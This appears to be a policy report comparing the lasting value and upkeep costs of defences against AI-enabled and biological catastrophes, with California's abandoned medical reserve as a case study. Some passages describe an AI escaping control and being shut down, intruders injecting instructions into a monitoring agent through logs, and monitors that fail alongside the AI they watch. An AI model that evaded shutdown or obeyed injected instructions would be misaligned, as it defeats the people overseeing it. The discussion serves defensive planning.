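Protection can also last if it covers a whole class of threat, as memory-safe languages do for memory errors and filters do for airborne germs. But it doesn't stop threats outside that class. A program written in Rust can still let the wrong person log in because its designer misunderstood who should have access, and a better AI model may be better at finding such mistakes.

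Other defences, such as media detectors and AI safety tests, have to change as fast as the threat. Money for updates is not always enough to keep detectors working. Richings and colleagues acknowledge that fakes may one day contain no traces that software can learn to recognise, and retraining would then achieve nothing. They think the only remaining option would be to establish where a recording came from, for example through watermarks that generators add to their output. But they also expect determined users to remove or imitate the watermarks, or to train generators that don't add them.

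## Which investments against AI risk last, and what they cost to keep

People who have downloaded an image generator can keep making fakes with it whatever its developer later decides, and the same is true of more dangerous models. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point out that nobody can recall a model once its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are public, and that users can remove its safeguards at little cost. If a public model can help someone design a pathogen or break into a water company, that help stays available. The need for protection has no obvious end date, so buyers need to know what each kind of protection costs to keep for decades.

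### Reusable respirators

A respirator works against a pathogen designed with AI help for the same reason it works against flu. Any pathogen has to enter the body to harm anyone, and the lungs are the easiest way in. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who leads biosecurity work at the funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), based his 2025 plan *The four pillars* on this constraint. In a later post, *How I think about catastrophic biological risk*, he estimates that attacks on people, rather than on crops or the environment, make up more than 95% of biological risk. That is his own judgement, but respirators would still be useful if the true share were much lower.

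His plan favours elastomeric respirators, which are rubber or silicone masks with replaceable filters. They typically keep out at least 99% of particles, cost less than $50 and work for six months on one set of filters. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators* puts the price at $20 to $40, compared with about $1 for a disposable N95. It estimates that the roughly 50 million essential workers in the United States, using one N95 a day each, would need 9 billion over six months, at a cost of $9 billion. Giving each worker one reusable respirator would cost about $1.5 billion and take up a small fraction of the storage space. Yet the great majority of respirators in the national stockpile are disposable, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Reusable respirators are needed in the Strategic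 National Stockpile* (2025).

Estimates of how long reusable respirators last in storage differ by a factor of two. *The four pillars* gives more than ten years. In a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Snyder-Beattie gave 20 years for a one-piece silicone model, and added that "more tests could be good". *Tips for Managing Personal Protective Equipment in Your Stockpile* (Moore, Greenawald and Cichowicz, 2025), a guide from the federal laboratory that tests respirators, gives an example in which the facepiece lasts ten years and the filter five. The longer and shorter estimates could both be right, because the shelf life a manufacturer states can be much shorter than a product's real life, as it is for many drugs. Moore and colleagues report that 98% of sampled disposable respirators aged five to 12 years still met the performance requirements. But the silicone model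 is a recent design, so nobody has yet stored one for 20 years.

In American workplaces, the manufacturer's date usually determines how long employers can rely on a respirator. If a manufacturer sets a shelf life when it seeks federal approval, the approval lapses when the shelf life ends, and employers can no longer use the respirator to meet their legal duty to protect staff. A power company that bought respirators based on the 20-year figure might still have to replace its filters three times in that period.

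Those filters are easy to leave out of the budget. Snyder-Beattie hopes to get the respirator's price down to $10, or 50 cents per person per year over 20 years. If a set of filters costs a quarter of the price (an assumption) and lasts five years, the cost rises to about 88 cents. The Federation of American Scientists estimates $3 per worker per year, which matches a $30 respirator replaced every ten years. Adding one change of filters raises that to $3.75, or 12.5% of the purchase price each year. That is still a small sum for an employer. The Federation estimates that an infected employee costs $340 a day, so spending $3 per worker per year pays for itself if it prevents one lost day a year among 113 workers.

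The budget for the whole programme is less certain. *The four pillars* proposes stockpiling 30 million respirators for less than $500 million, which allows under $17 each, including any delivery costs. At $50 each, the respirators alone would cost $1.5 billion, so the plan depends on a much lower price, which some overseas manufacturers already claim to offer. The plan is also to get a respirator to critical workers within 24 hours, which requires a current list of those workers and their addresses. If 15% changed jobs each year, more than half the names on an unrevised list would be wrong after five years.

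Equipment that protects better can cost far more to keep. Powered respirators, which blow filtered air into a hood or mask, need batteries that age in storage. Relias Media's *As H1N1 pandemic flu stockpiles expire, hospitals turn to reusables* reports that a battery costs $130 and a charger $900. It also cites one specialist's estimate that stockpiling powered respirators costs 20 to 30 times as much as stockpiling any other type. A few would still be useful for people ordinary respirators don't fit, including men with beards.

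### Clean air and early detection

People have to take their respirators off to eat and sleep, so Snyder-Beattie also wants buildings that keep pathogens out. He is partly thinking of mirror bacteria. These hypothetical organisms, built from mirror images of life's usual molecules, might persist in soil and dust. Better AI would do little to help a pathogen get past air filters or survive germicidal ultraviolet light, but filters clog, fans fail and lamps dim. The fault can be hidden, because a lamp can still glow when it no longer kills germs effectively.

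Snyder-Beattie doubts that ultraviolet lamps could be everywhere within two years, so he looks first to things people already own. About 60% of American houses have furnace fans strong enough to push air through a high-grade filter, and householders might be able to make filters from fibreglass insulation. Rooms could also be filled with a vapour of triethylene glycol, a chemical that gas companies already use in large quantities. In a sealed room it cut airborne germs by a factor of about 10,000 in the best case, but he expects a factor of only about 30 in a real building, because the air keeps changing.

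These materials cost almost nothing to keep because people maintain them for other reasons. The asset is the knowledge of how to use them. Snyder-Beattie wants to put that knowledge into a tested guidebook, which would cost perhaps $5 million to $10 million a year. A guidebook can go out of date, for example if new houses have different heating systems. He stresses that the improvised filters work in theory but have not yet been shown to work in practice. In the interview, he said nobody was working full time on testing them.

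Detection has to run continuously. Hospitals usually notice a new disease when patients have symptoms they can't explain, which would be too late for an airborne disease that, like HIV, caused few symptoms for years. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, so doctors don't need to know what they are looking for. The Nucleic Acid Observatory, one of the groups Snyder-Beattie's team funds, samples wastewater and swabs passengers on the Boston subway. *The four pillars* sets a goal of detecting any new pathogen by the time it has infected 0.1% of people. If infections doubled every three days, half the population would be infected 27 days later.

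The plan's estimated cost is less than about $100 million a year. At a 3% discount rate, the present value of that cost is up to $860 million over ten years, $2.0 billion over thirty years and $3.3 billion for indefinite operation. Nearly all of that is upkeep. A country that stopped paying would lose almost all the protection at once, whereas its respirators would stay usable for years.

AI could make detection harder or easier. An attacker might use it to design a virus that works like a known one but has an unfamiliar genetic sequence. Software that checks sequences against a list could miss it. Snyder-Beattie replies that if AI can redesign a virus, it should also be able to recognise the result, and that checking should take less work than creating. This somewhat understates the defender's task, because the defender has to check everything in a city's sewage while the attacker needs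 only one design that works. An alarm triggered by any sequence that is rapidly becoming more common would stay useful for longer, since it would work even if nobody knew what the sequence did. But current methods could still miss a dangerous bacterium that resembles common ones, because technicians filter those out to make the rest easier to read.

### Food and medicine reserves

Drugs are more likely than respirators to become obsolete. *The four pillars* notes that the Soviet weapons programme engineered plague to resist more than 15 antibiotics. A stock of antibiotics can therefore pass every laboratory test and still fail against a strain designed to resist it. Vaccines are expensive for defenders even if they don't become obsolete. Snyder-Beattie notes that the United States spent over $1 billion on smallpox vaccine after the attacks of September 2001, while a researcher made a virus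 related to smallpox for about $100,000. That comparison leaves out upkeep, and if a vaccine needed replacing every ten years, keeping it for ever would multiply the defender's cost by 3.9 at a 3% discount rate.

Food doesn't become obsolete when AI improves. Gruetzemacher wants food reserves mainly so that officials could take drastic action against an AI system that had escaped control. Cutting networks or electricity to stop it could make food deliveries fail within days, and officials might hesitate too long if people had nothing else to eat. He says food is probably the easiest place to start because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a catastrophe, but that no state has acted on their work. He doesn't say what a reserve would cost, and the cost per person depends heavily on what it contains.

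Rotation suits food better than most emergency supplies because people eat every day. A country that held 90 days of food with a storage life of two years would have to route about an eighth of the food it normally eats through the reserve. Its continuing costs would then be mostly warehouses, handling and the money tied up in stock. The reserve would also have to work without the systems that officials had shut down. Staff at a warehouse with a computerised inventory and electric doors might be unable to distribute the food, so they would need paper records and practice in using them.

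### Switches and separate networks

A switch that physically cuts the power to a data centre cannot be hacked remotely. RAND researchers are looking for limits that even a superintelligent system could not get around, and Gruetzemacher builds on their work by proposing two examples. Every large power station would have a manual shut-off, and two people would have to verify their identities in person to restart the station. Robots would have a hardware check that stopped them working unless they regularly received coded permission from equipment under human control.

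Such switches can still lose value as their mechanisms develop hidden faults and operators forget procedures they never use. For convenience, staff also add connections between networks that were meant to stay separate, such as a remote login for a contractor, so somebody has to keep looking for them. Even a perfectly maintained switch would protect less each year if ordinary devices became able to run highly capable models. Gruetzemacher notes that cutting off data centres works only if the AI depends on them, and an AI that had spread across home computers might not.

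He wants automatic shut-offs to fail safe, so that a broken one disconnects the system. This removes one kind of hidden fault, because the failure is obvious at once. Every failure also interrupts service, which might be acceptable for a chatbot but would be dangerous for a power grid.

### Laws and endowments

A law can keep other assets ready by making someone responsible for them. The Federation of American Scientists proposes requiring employers that receive federal emergency funds to hold at least one reusable respirator for each critical worker. Regulators would raise the minimum standard from time to time, and employers would meet it when they replaced expired stock, which they would have to do anyway. The law would move the cost of upkeep to employers without reducing it, and would add the cost of inspecting them.

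A rule's legal form seems to affect how long it lasts. A 2023 American executive order set safety standards and reporting requirements for developers of advanced AI, and the next president revoked it less than 15 months later. A statute is usually harder to repeal, and a technical code can outlast many governments. Zaremba cites the National Electrical Code as one of the layers that made electricity safe. One order and one code are too few to estimate how long AI rules survive.

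How long a rule lasts also depends on its wording. A rule requiring respirators to filter 99% of particles can last for decades, while one requiring detectors to recognise a list of current image generators may be out of date within months. Existing rules can also prevent people from using an asset. American employers who hand out reusable respirators must usually run a full protection programme that includes medical evaluations, which could delay distribution in an emergency. The Federation wants regulators to say beforehand when they would relax these requirements.

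An endowment pays for upkeep from investment returns. If it earns 3% a year after inflation, it needs $8.6 million to provide $1 million a year for ten years, $19.8 million for thirty years and $33.3 million to do so forever. At that rate, the $130 million in grants that the OpenAI Foundation was finalising would provide about $3.9 million a year if it were invested permanently.

Money held in an endowment can't buy protection today. If the danger is greatest in the next few years, a donor may do better to spend most of the money now and accept that the protection will fade. An endowment's purpose can also become obsolete. A trust allowed to buy only one kind of deepfake detector will keep paying for it after it stops working. A very broad purpose avoids this problem, but the trust may gradually stop funding resilience.

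### The proposals compared

In the table, "gap" means that the comparison has no sourced figure. Somebody may well have measured it.

| Investment | What wears out | How long it lasts | Yearly upkeep, share of price | Does AI progress devalue it? | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reusable respirators | Filters, then facepieces | Filters 5 years, facepieces 10 (20 claimed) | 10% to 13% | Hardly | Moderate on shelf life; costs come from advocates |
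| Air filters and germicidal light | Filters, fans, lamps | Gap | Gap | Hardly | Weak for improvised methods |
| Pathogen surveillance | Staff skill, equipment, software | As long as someone pays | Nearly all the cost is yearly | Partly, through redesigned pathogens | Weak: pilots and one planner's estimate |
| Medicine reserves | The drugs | Varies by drug, often longer than the label | 20% for a five-year product, before storage | Yes, if attackers design around the drug | Strong on storage, weak on AI |
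| Food reserves | Food and packaging | Gap | Gap; rotation lowers it | Hardly | Weak |
| Shut-off and separate networks | Switches, skill, separation itself | Gap | Gap | Partly, as AI spreads to more devices | Weak: proposals, plus evidence from other backups |
| Laws and standards | Enforcement, technical detail | Until repeal or revision | Gap; employers bear much of it | Detailed rules, yes | Weak: a few examples |
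| Endowed funds | Buying power | Indefinitely, if spending stays within returns | None beyond management fees | Only if the purpose is narrow | Arithmetic only |

Physical defences are the least likely to become obsolete, but upkeep figures are missing for most of them. A government can't yet tell whether it would be cheaper to maintain clean air in its hospitals or a tested shut-off at its power stations. Operators of existing filters, lamps and emergency switches must have maintenance records, and collecting them would be a cheap way to fill some of the gaps.

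### Gruetzemacher's claim that work can begin at once

Gruetzemacher calls resilience measures "politically tractable and immediately actionable". He contrasts them with slowing AI development, which is contentious, and with making AI reliably share human aims, which may not be technically possible in time. If he is right, governments have little excuse for waiting. But starting a measure is easier than maintaining it, and most of his measures need both. He doesn't make this distinction himself.

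| Proposal | Done once | Needed permanently |
|---|---|---|
| Manual shut-off for power stations | Fitting the switches | Testing, guarding, training operators |
| Robots that stop without human permission | Designing the hardware | Issuing permissions and protecting the codes |
| Automatic circuit breakers | Building the mechanism | Revising the triggers, investigating false alarms |
| A list of ways that control could be lost for good | A first version | Repeating the exercise as AI changes |
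| Monitoring of equipment that could make pathogens | Passing the law | Inspecting and enforcing |
| Reserves of food, medicine and power | The first purchase | Replacement, storage and practice |

All six need some upkeep after they are built. The manual shut-off needs the least, because the switch could stay useful for decades with modest testing. The robot permissions need the most, because someone would have to run a secure service for as long as any of the robots were working. A long failure of that service would stop all the robots.

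He gives no figures for building or maintaining these measures. He comes closest to discussing upkeep when he says that listing the dangers would "likely need to be an ongoing process". He adds that the work would need significant resources and that it is unclear which organisations could manage it.

His case for political tractability rests mainly on comparisons with the automatic shut-offs that stock exchanges, nuclear plants and electricity grids already have. He expects similar devices for AI to meet little resistance, and he sees signs that American leaders are interested in securing infrastructure. This is plausible for small domestic measures, but he writes that regulating dangerous technologies is more politically challenging and that preparing to shut down infrastructure against a hostile AI would take a lot of political capital. Many of the measures may also have limited effect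 unless other countries adopt them. If food reserves are the easiest step and no state has taken it, political interest has not yet led to action.

Neglecting upkeep could be especially harmful here. Gruetzemacher argues that resilience will make leaders more willing to order a shutdown and may deter an AI system from trying to take control. Both effects depend on the reserves being real. If a leader cut the power because the inventory showed 90 days of food, but most of it had spoiled, the shutdown would cause the catastrophe that the reserve was meant to prevent.

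### A small portfolio for ten years, thirty years and for ever

To see how the costs add up, suppose a regional government spends $1 million on each of four assets: reusable respirators, a stock of medicines, a trained response team, and software that detects AI-generated images. It keeps all four fully ready for as long as the danger lasts.

| Input | Value | Sourced or assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Price of each asset | $1 million | Assumed |
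| Life of respirator facepieces and filters | 10 and 5 years | Sourced: Moore and colleagues, Federation of American Scientists |
| Filters' share of the respirator price | 25% | Assumed |
| Respirator storage and checks | 1% of price a year | Assumed |
| Shelf life of medicines | 5 years | Assumed |
| Medicine storage, transport and staff | 33 cents per dollar of goods bought | Sourced: US national stockpile, 2015–2021 |
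| Team upkeep | 16.4% of set-up cost a year | Sourced: US Ebola treatment centres |
| Protection the software loses | 21% a year | Sourced: average of two specialised image detectors |
| Cost of restoring that protection | In proportion to the original price | Assumed |
| Discount rate | 3% | Assumed |

The sourced figures for medicines and the team come from public health, so applying them to AI incidents is an assumption. Upkeep averages about $775,000 a year, or 19% of the $4 million purchase price. The next table gives present costs, including the purchase, in millions of dollars.

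| Asset | 10 years | 30 years | Indefinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reusable respirators | 1.3 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Medicines | 2.4 | 5.6 | 9.4 |
| Trained team | 2.4 | 4.2 | 6.5 |
| Detection software | 2.8 | 5.2 | 8.0 |
| **Total** | **9.0** | **18.0** | **28.9** |
| **Share that is upkeep** | **55%** | **78%** | **86%** |

The totals come from unrounded figures. Upkeep costs more than the purchase over ten years, and about three and a half times as much over thirty. To give the region these assets permanently, a donor would have to add an endowment of about $25 million to the $4 million purchase.

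The respirators cost least in every column, mainly because most of the equipment needs replacing only once a decade. The table leaves out benefits, so the respirators aren't necessarily the best buy. The four assets protect against different things, so a region short of trained people can't make up for that shortage with cheap respirators.

Changing one input at a time shows which inputs matter. Where a row has two values, its two totals follow the same order.

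| Change | 10 years | 30 years | Indefinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.0 | 18.0 | 28.9 |
| Software loses 11% or 51% a year | 8.1 or 11.6 | 16.0 or 23.9 | 25.5 or 38.9 |
| Discount rate is 5% or 1% | 8.5 or 9.5 | 14.9 or 22.4 | 18.6 or 80.5 |
| Medicines last 10.5 years | 8.1 | 16.0 | 25.4 |
| Team costs rise 1.5% a year faster than prices | 9.1 | 18.7 | 34.3 |
| Facepieces last 20 years | 9.0 | 17.4 | 27.6 |

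Over ten years, the total cost depends most on how fast the software ages. Estimates of that rate range from 11%, for general-purpose AI models used as detectors, to 51%, for a specialised detector measured by how far it beats chance. Over thirty years, the ageing rate and the discount rate matter about equally. For indefinite exposure, the discount rate matters most, because cutting it from 3% to 1% nearly triples the total cost. No experiment can settle which discount rate to use, so anyone who quotes a single price for permanent protection should state the rate behind it.

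By contrast, the disagreement over whether facepieces last 10 or 20 years hardly affects the total. Better storage tests would still be worthwhile for a buyer of 30 million respirators. This region would save more by testing its medicines, if they are of a kind that lasts well past the expiry date on the label.

The software is also the asset the region should be least willing to own. Renting a detection service would suit the region better, for the same reasons that a contracted service suited the water company.

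### Could AI do the upkeep?

If AI systems could test generators, patch software, watch for intruders and check inventories for almost nothing, these estimates would be much too high. AI models already help defenders find flaws in software. Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* that a tool which finds and fixes vulnerabilities can have a "lasting positive impact"; at least the fixes would remain after the tool was no longer used.

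Cheap AI labour has a limited effect on the portfolio, though, because respirators and medicines account for 52% of yearly upkeep, and most of that pays for physical goods. Even if AI maintained the team and the software for free, the bill would fall by less than half. In an invented but less extreme case, where AI cut the cost of the software's upkeep by 80% and the team's by a quarter, the bill would fall by about 27%. AI might also lower the price of medicines or masks, but that would reduce the purchase cost too, so upkeep would remain a large share.

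Attackers can use the same technology. If each update to the detection software cost a fifth as much but the software went out of date five times as fast, the yearly bill would be unchanged. Savings from automation are more secure where the threat doesn't adapt, as when an AI system monitors a transformer's oil samples for damp.

A more serious objection is that automated upkeep makes protection depend on the kind of system it is supposed to guard against. Simons and colleagues describe one way this can fail, in which an AI agent does not distinguish its owner's instructions from those an attacker has hidden in the material it reads. An agent that monitors a company's network reads records of all activity there, including an intruder's, so the intruder may be able to give it instructions through those records.

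A monitor can also fail at the same time as the AI system it watches. Suppose an automated monitor catches 99% of faults in ordinary use, but one AI incident in five disables it, perhaps because the monitor and the AI system rely on the same model or cloud provider. The monitor would then work in fewer than 80% of AI incidents. Routine tests would still show 99%, because they take place when nothing else is wrong.

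Gruetzemacher describes a slower version of the same problem, in which society comes to rely on AI in important sectors while people lose the skills and institutions they would need to take back control. Automated upkeep could contribute to this if nobody remembered how to inspect a switch by hand. He also discusses a proposal by Vermeer, a RAND researcher, for an AI that hunts down rogue AI systems. To be effective, it would probably need to be as unconstrained as its target, so its owners would have a second dangerous system to control.

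The objection applies to some assets more than others. A health ministry can safely let AI track expiry dates, because a pandemic won't usually disable the software and a clerk can check the boxes. AI can also rewrite old code if people and independent tools test the result before anyone installs it. Using a model from another developer lowers the risk of a shared failure, although models trained in similar ways may have the same weaknesses. A shut-off switch for AI systems is different, because the AI would be maintaining a device that exists to stop it. People would have to keep the keys, run the final test and be able to operate the switch with every network down.

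Keeping people involved uses up part of the saving. In the portfolio, cutting the cost of maintaining the software by 80% would save $168,000 a year. If the region spent $60,000 of that on staff who regularly tested the software with the AI tools switched off, it would still save $108,000 and would know how well it could manage without the tools.

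## Why upkeep is cut and what keeps it funded

A government can stop paying for upkeep even when it knows what the upkeep costs. California did this in 2011, when it stopped funding a medical reserve it had bought about five years earlier.

### California's medical reserve

In 2006, as avian flu spread in birds, Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger proposed spending $400 million to prepare for a pandemic and other disasters. The California Department of Finance's *Preparing for Natural and Intentional Disasters* (2006) lists two mobile hospitals, 7,183 ventilators and 3.7 million courses of antiviral medicine among the planned purchases. This was one-time spending, and the legislature's budget analyst questioned it, according to California Healthline's *State Analyst Questions Emergency Preparedness Proposal* (2006).

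The state eventually bought three 200-bed hospitals for $18.3 million, according to California Healthline's *State Officials Seek Ways To Cut Costs Associated With Mobile Hospitals*. The hospitals were part of a reserve that also included 50 million N95 respirators, 2,400 portable ventilators and kits for 21,000 extra beds. ABC7 News put the price of the whole reserve at $166.5 million. Some figures are higher, and a reporter who investigated the programme told the Center for Public Integrity that it cost "$200 million-plus" to set up. The figures may cover different items.

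Storing and maintaining the reserve cost $5.8 million a year, or 3.5% of the lower price. The mobile hospitals accounted for $1.7 million of that, about 9% of their purchase price. They were expensive to keep because the manufacturer had to be able to get them running within 72 hours, under a contract described in the Los Angeles Times' *State purchases 3 mobile hospitals*. Upkeep of everything else cost less than 3% of its price a year.

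When Jerry Brown became governor in 2011, he faced a $26 billion deficit. His first budget cut $1.727 million for storing and maintaining the hospitals (State of California, *Emergency Medical Services Authority*, 2011). The state also stopped paying for the rest of the reserve. Together, the two cuts saved about $1 in every $22,000 of a $129 billion budget. Legislators from both parties agreed to the hospital cut, Assemblywoman Bonnie Lowenthal wrote in the Los Angeles Times (*Save California's 'hospitals in a box'*). She warned that unmaintained hospitals would be "as good as useless" in a disaster, because staff would need time to recalibrate the equipment and replace the medicines.

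Officials then looked for cheaper ways to keep the equipment, or for someone to take it. They considered leasing out two of the hospitals, allowing up to seven days to set them up, and shipping them to Haiti. California Healthline's *State Mulls Donating, Selling Reserve Medical Equipment* reports that lawmakers discussed selling equipment on eBay. The state also planned to give supplies to counties and charities, but without money for storage. By 2013 the director of the agency in charge told a senate hearing that it had spent two years "scraping together funds" for the hospitals, according to the Idyllwild Town Crier (2013). The agency had moved Southern California's only unit north to save money and was turning to a federal grant as a stopgap. A bill to provide $2 million for upkeep passed the state Assembly but went no further, one of its authors later wrote in CalMatters.

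When Covid-19 arrived, two of the three mobile hospitals were still in storage and the state could have deployed them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Officials long warned funding cuts would leave California vulnerable to pandemic* (2020). Local agencies had divided up the third. But the two in storage were only shelters, without biomedical equipment or medical supplies, according to RedState's *CA Dismantled Its Mobile Hospital System, Ventilator, Respirator Stockpiles in 2011* (2020), a partisan website's summary of a Los Angeles Times investigation. The state had given the 2,400 ventilators to local hospitals and health departments, and equipment dealers recalled that many were later resold. It had also used some of its respirators without replacing them, which left about 21 million. RedState reported that all 21 million had expired, while KFF Health News' *As California Taps Pandemic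 Stockpile for Bird Flu* says only that some had.

The $5.8 million a year would not have prevented all of this, because it paid for storage and maintenance but apparently not for replacing most goods as they expired. If respirators cost $1 each and had a five-year shelf life, replacing 50 million of them would have added $10 million a year. Keeping the reserve fully ready would have cost nearly 10% of its price each year, almost three times the figure newspapers quoted in 2020. But expired respirators often still filter well, so even $5.8 million a year would have preserved much of their value if the state had also replaced the ones it used.

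### What voters reward

Many political scientists explain cuts like California's by how people vote. The best-known evidence comes from *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009), which compared federal disaster spending with votes in 3,141 American counties at the presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. The study separated relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood protection and firefighter training. It compared each county with itself over time and allowed for national swings, so lasting differences between counties could not produce the result.

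Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on disaster preparedness prevented more than $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in total. Yet the president's party gained no votes on average from preparedness spending, while it did gain votes where it had spent money on relief. A president who wants to be re-elected therefore has little reason to prepare. They suggest that voters may reward relief because it is paid to particular people, while preparedness protects everyone a little. The benefits of preparedness may also come after the president has left office, and nobody can see the damage that a levee prevented.

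Later work has confirmed only the finding that relief wins votes. Several studies reached it too, but they did not measure spending on prevention, according to *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024). In that paper's national surveys, a large majority of Americans wanted more spending on preventing and preparing for disasters, even if it meant higher taxes or less money for other programmes. Respondents also rewarded hypothetical candidates more for prevention than for relief.

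Gilens and colleagues found that ballot measures on disaster prevention were as likely to pass as other ballot measures. This is some evidence that support for prevention extends beyond surveys, where people can express it without giving anything up. But campaigners may put forward only the measures they expect to win, so the finding doesn't show that every prevention project would be popular.

The two sets of results are compatible if voters value preparation but rarely hear about it. Voters can read what a project would do in a survey question or on a ballot paper, but a county's residents may never learn that the government paid for a flood plan. Politicians may also misjudge what voters want. Gilens and colleagues cite a study in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief than prevention. Nicholas Short, one of the three researchers, said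 in Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) that a backlash is unlikely if the spending isn't wasteful, has bipartisan support and is clearly explained.

None of this research measures how voters respond to upkeep. Healy and Malhotra's preparedness category includes projects that voters could see being built, so maintaining a warehouse of respirators might attract even less notice. California did not ask voters about the hospital cut, and legislators from both parties agreed to it, so neither party was well placed to blame the other.

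### New purchases and old equipment

Another explanation is that politicians get credit for new things and none for maintaining old ones. In 2007 California put one of its mobile hospitals on public display, with 30 tents covering an area the size of a football field, and then moved the hospitals to undisclosed locations. A display like that gives a governor more publicity than routine maintenance such as changing batteries.

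If this were the main cause, spending on new projects should hold up while upkeep falls. That did not happen in 2011, when California cut more than $11 billion from schools, universities, healthcare and other services. The explanation fits the years after the crisis better. The state had balanced its budget by 2013 but did not restore the reserve, and *Brown’s Decision on Funding Medical Supplies Understandable at the Time, Not Later*, a column in Fox and Hounds Daily, complains that Brown found money for a high-speed railway during that time. But this is only one comparison, and a critic chose it. The growing repair backlog in federal buildings also fits the explanation, although rising building costs contributed to it.

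How governments budget may matter as much as what the public can see. California bought the reserve with one-time money in a good year, but upkeep had to compete with schools and healthcare for funding every year. The cut would hurt patients in some future disaster, who didn't yet know they would be affected. Setting aside money for upkeep at the time of purchase would have avoided this yearly competition. At a 3% return, about $62 million in 2007 would have paid for storage and maintenance until 2020, and $193 million would have paid for them permanently. Permanent funding would have cost more than the reserve itself, and a legislature that had seen both prices together might have bought less.

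### Grants that rise after a disaster

A third explanation is that attention fades. After the attacks of September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed, the US Congress greatly expanded funding for state and local health departments to prepare for public health emergencies. The main grant, now called Public Health Emergency Preparedness, fell from about $940 million in 2002 to about $675 million in 2020, half the 2002 amount after inflation. The companion grant for hospitals fell from about $515 million in the early 2000s to about $276 million in 2020.

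Emergencies interrupted the decline only temporarily. In 2009 Congress provided roughly $1.4 billion in temporary grants for swine flu, but the regular grant then shrank further. After Covid-19 the regular grant rose to about $735 million in 2023, still less than half the 2002 amount after adjusting for inflation. In its 2026 budget, the White House then proposed ending both grants.

In California, the two grants together fell from $81 million in 2010 to $65 million in 2019, a loss of about a third after inflation. The hospital grant was 14% lower in 2021 than in 2013, according to ASPR's *Hospital Preparedness Program* (2021). The governor's latest budget proposal, for 2026–27, gives local public health preparedness $166.8 million, the same as the year before, according to the California Department of Public Health. A flat budget is still a small cut once prices rise. The $166.8 million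 probably includes other money, because it is much larger than the earlier federal grants.

Since 2020, California has again built up its stockpile and then cut it. Before Covid-19, the stockpile would barely have filled two basketball courts. It grew to fill 52 football fields during the pandemic, then shrank to about 12½ by November 2024. Facing another deficit, the state had by then cut funding for protective equipment by a third and planned to take nearly $40 million over four years from a $175 million disaster stockpile budget.

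Fading attention could explain this pattern, but so could a recession. Heavy cuts to local health departments began during the recession of 2007–09. State senator Richard Pan recalled that many health workers in Sacramento County had received layoff notices shortly before they went to work on the 2009 swine flu pandemic. The county is unlikely to have forgotten about pandemics while it was responding to one. Legislators also heard repeated warnings about the danger, including at hearings in 2013 and 2019, but gave priority to other things.

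So a deficit explains why California stopped paying in 2011 better than forgetfulness does. But it doesn't explain why the state failed to resume payment once it had money again. Low visibility and fading attention seem more important there. Personal experience of disasters may not help much either. Gilens and colleagues cite research that found it had no lasting effect on support for preparation.

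The imbalance extends beyond the United States. Fan, Kim and colleagues estimate in *Financing the Pandemic Cycle* that $91.6 billion went to health support for Covid-19 between 2020 and 2023, mostly for the response, compared with roughly $10 billion a year for pandemic preparedness. They attribute the low spending on preparedness partly to time preference, the tendency to value immediate rewards over later ones. Some imbalance is reasonable, because a response can concentrate on the disease that has appeared.

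### When a cut is right

Some of California's equipment might have done little good in 2020. The state spent $187 million on temporary care sites that treated 3,582 patients, according to Thompson's *California Learns Costly Pandemic Lesson About Hospitals*. That is about $52,000 per patient. One site, a 400-bed hospital in a former basketball arena, treated nine people in ten weeks. Ordinary hospitals absorbed most of the surge because the state relaxed its limits on patients per nurse and hospitals brought in temporary staff. The five mobile hospitals that California obtained from the federal government also got little use during the pandemic.

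This suggests that nurses were scarcer than places to put beds, so three more field hospitals would probably have saved few lives from Covid-19. But extra space was useful next to an existing hospital. An official told ASPR TRACIE, a federal information service for medical preparedness, that tents nearly doubled the size of some emergency departments. The respirators and ventilators would probably have helped more than the field hospitals, because hospitals were rationing masks and rushing to rent ventilators.

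The hospitals were also meant for earthquakes, and Covid-19 is weak evidence of their value in one. If an earthquake severe enough to need them had a 2% chance of happening each year (an invented figure), their $1.7 million upkeep would be worthwhile as long as they prevented more than about $86 million of harm in such an earthquake, or about nine deaths valued at $10 million each. That seems achievable because three quarters of California's hospitals are in earthquake zones, but the state would have to show that it could staff the tents when the earthquake had also affected local nurses.

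An owner who weighs an asset's protection against its upkeep, and against other uses of the money, can get the answer wrong and still have made a proper decision. Neglect is different because nobody makes the comparison. To separate the two, an outsider can ask whether the owner put four things in writing before the money stopped:

1. How much protection the asset would deliver today, against which threat, based on a recent test.
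2. What the money will pay for instead, and why that is worth more.
3. Who will provide the lost protection, with what funding, or a plain statement that nobody will.
4. What change in the threat or the budget would lead the owner to reconsider, and when someone will check.

California's 2011 cut does badly on this test. Officials explored cheaper options for the hospitals, and closing a $26 billion deficit was a serious alternative use of the money. But the state gave supplies to counties without funding their storage, and the counties said at the time that storing them would be difficult. A fourth answer, a promise to reconsider the cut once the budget was balanced, might have helped most, because it would have made the state do so in 2013, seven years before the pandemic.

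The more recent cut is easier to justify. In late 2024 the state still had 101 million masks, 26 million more than its guideline recommended for 90 days. A law passed in 2020 also makes hospitals responsible for part of the protection by requiring them to keep three months' supply of their own. That judgment would change if inspectors found that hospitals weren't keeping those supplies.

Some of the Ebola treatment centres that closed may also pass, because three of them said the threat seemed smaller than before. New York City's unmaintained ventilators would not pass, because the city had never funded their upkeep and so never decided to stop funding it.

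### Finland's levy

Finland pays for much of its emergency supply through a small levy on electricity and fuels, which consumers pay as part of their energy bills. In the years before Covid-19, the levy raised a little over €40 million a year, or about €8 per person. It is the main regular income of a fund that the National Emergency Supply Agency manages under a 1992 law, separately from the ordinary state budget. The agency therefore doesn't have to compete with services such as schools for that money each year, although parliament can still change the law.

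The fund pays for reserves such as grain and fuel. Finland also requires companies to hold some reserves themselves. Drug manufacturers and importers, for example, must keep several months' supply of certain medicines, which they can rotate through their normal sales. The whole system therefore costs more than the levy raises.

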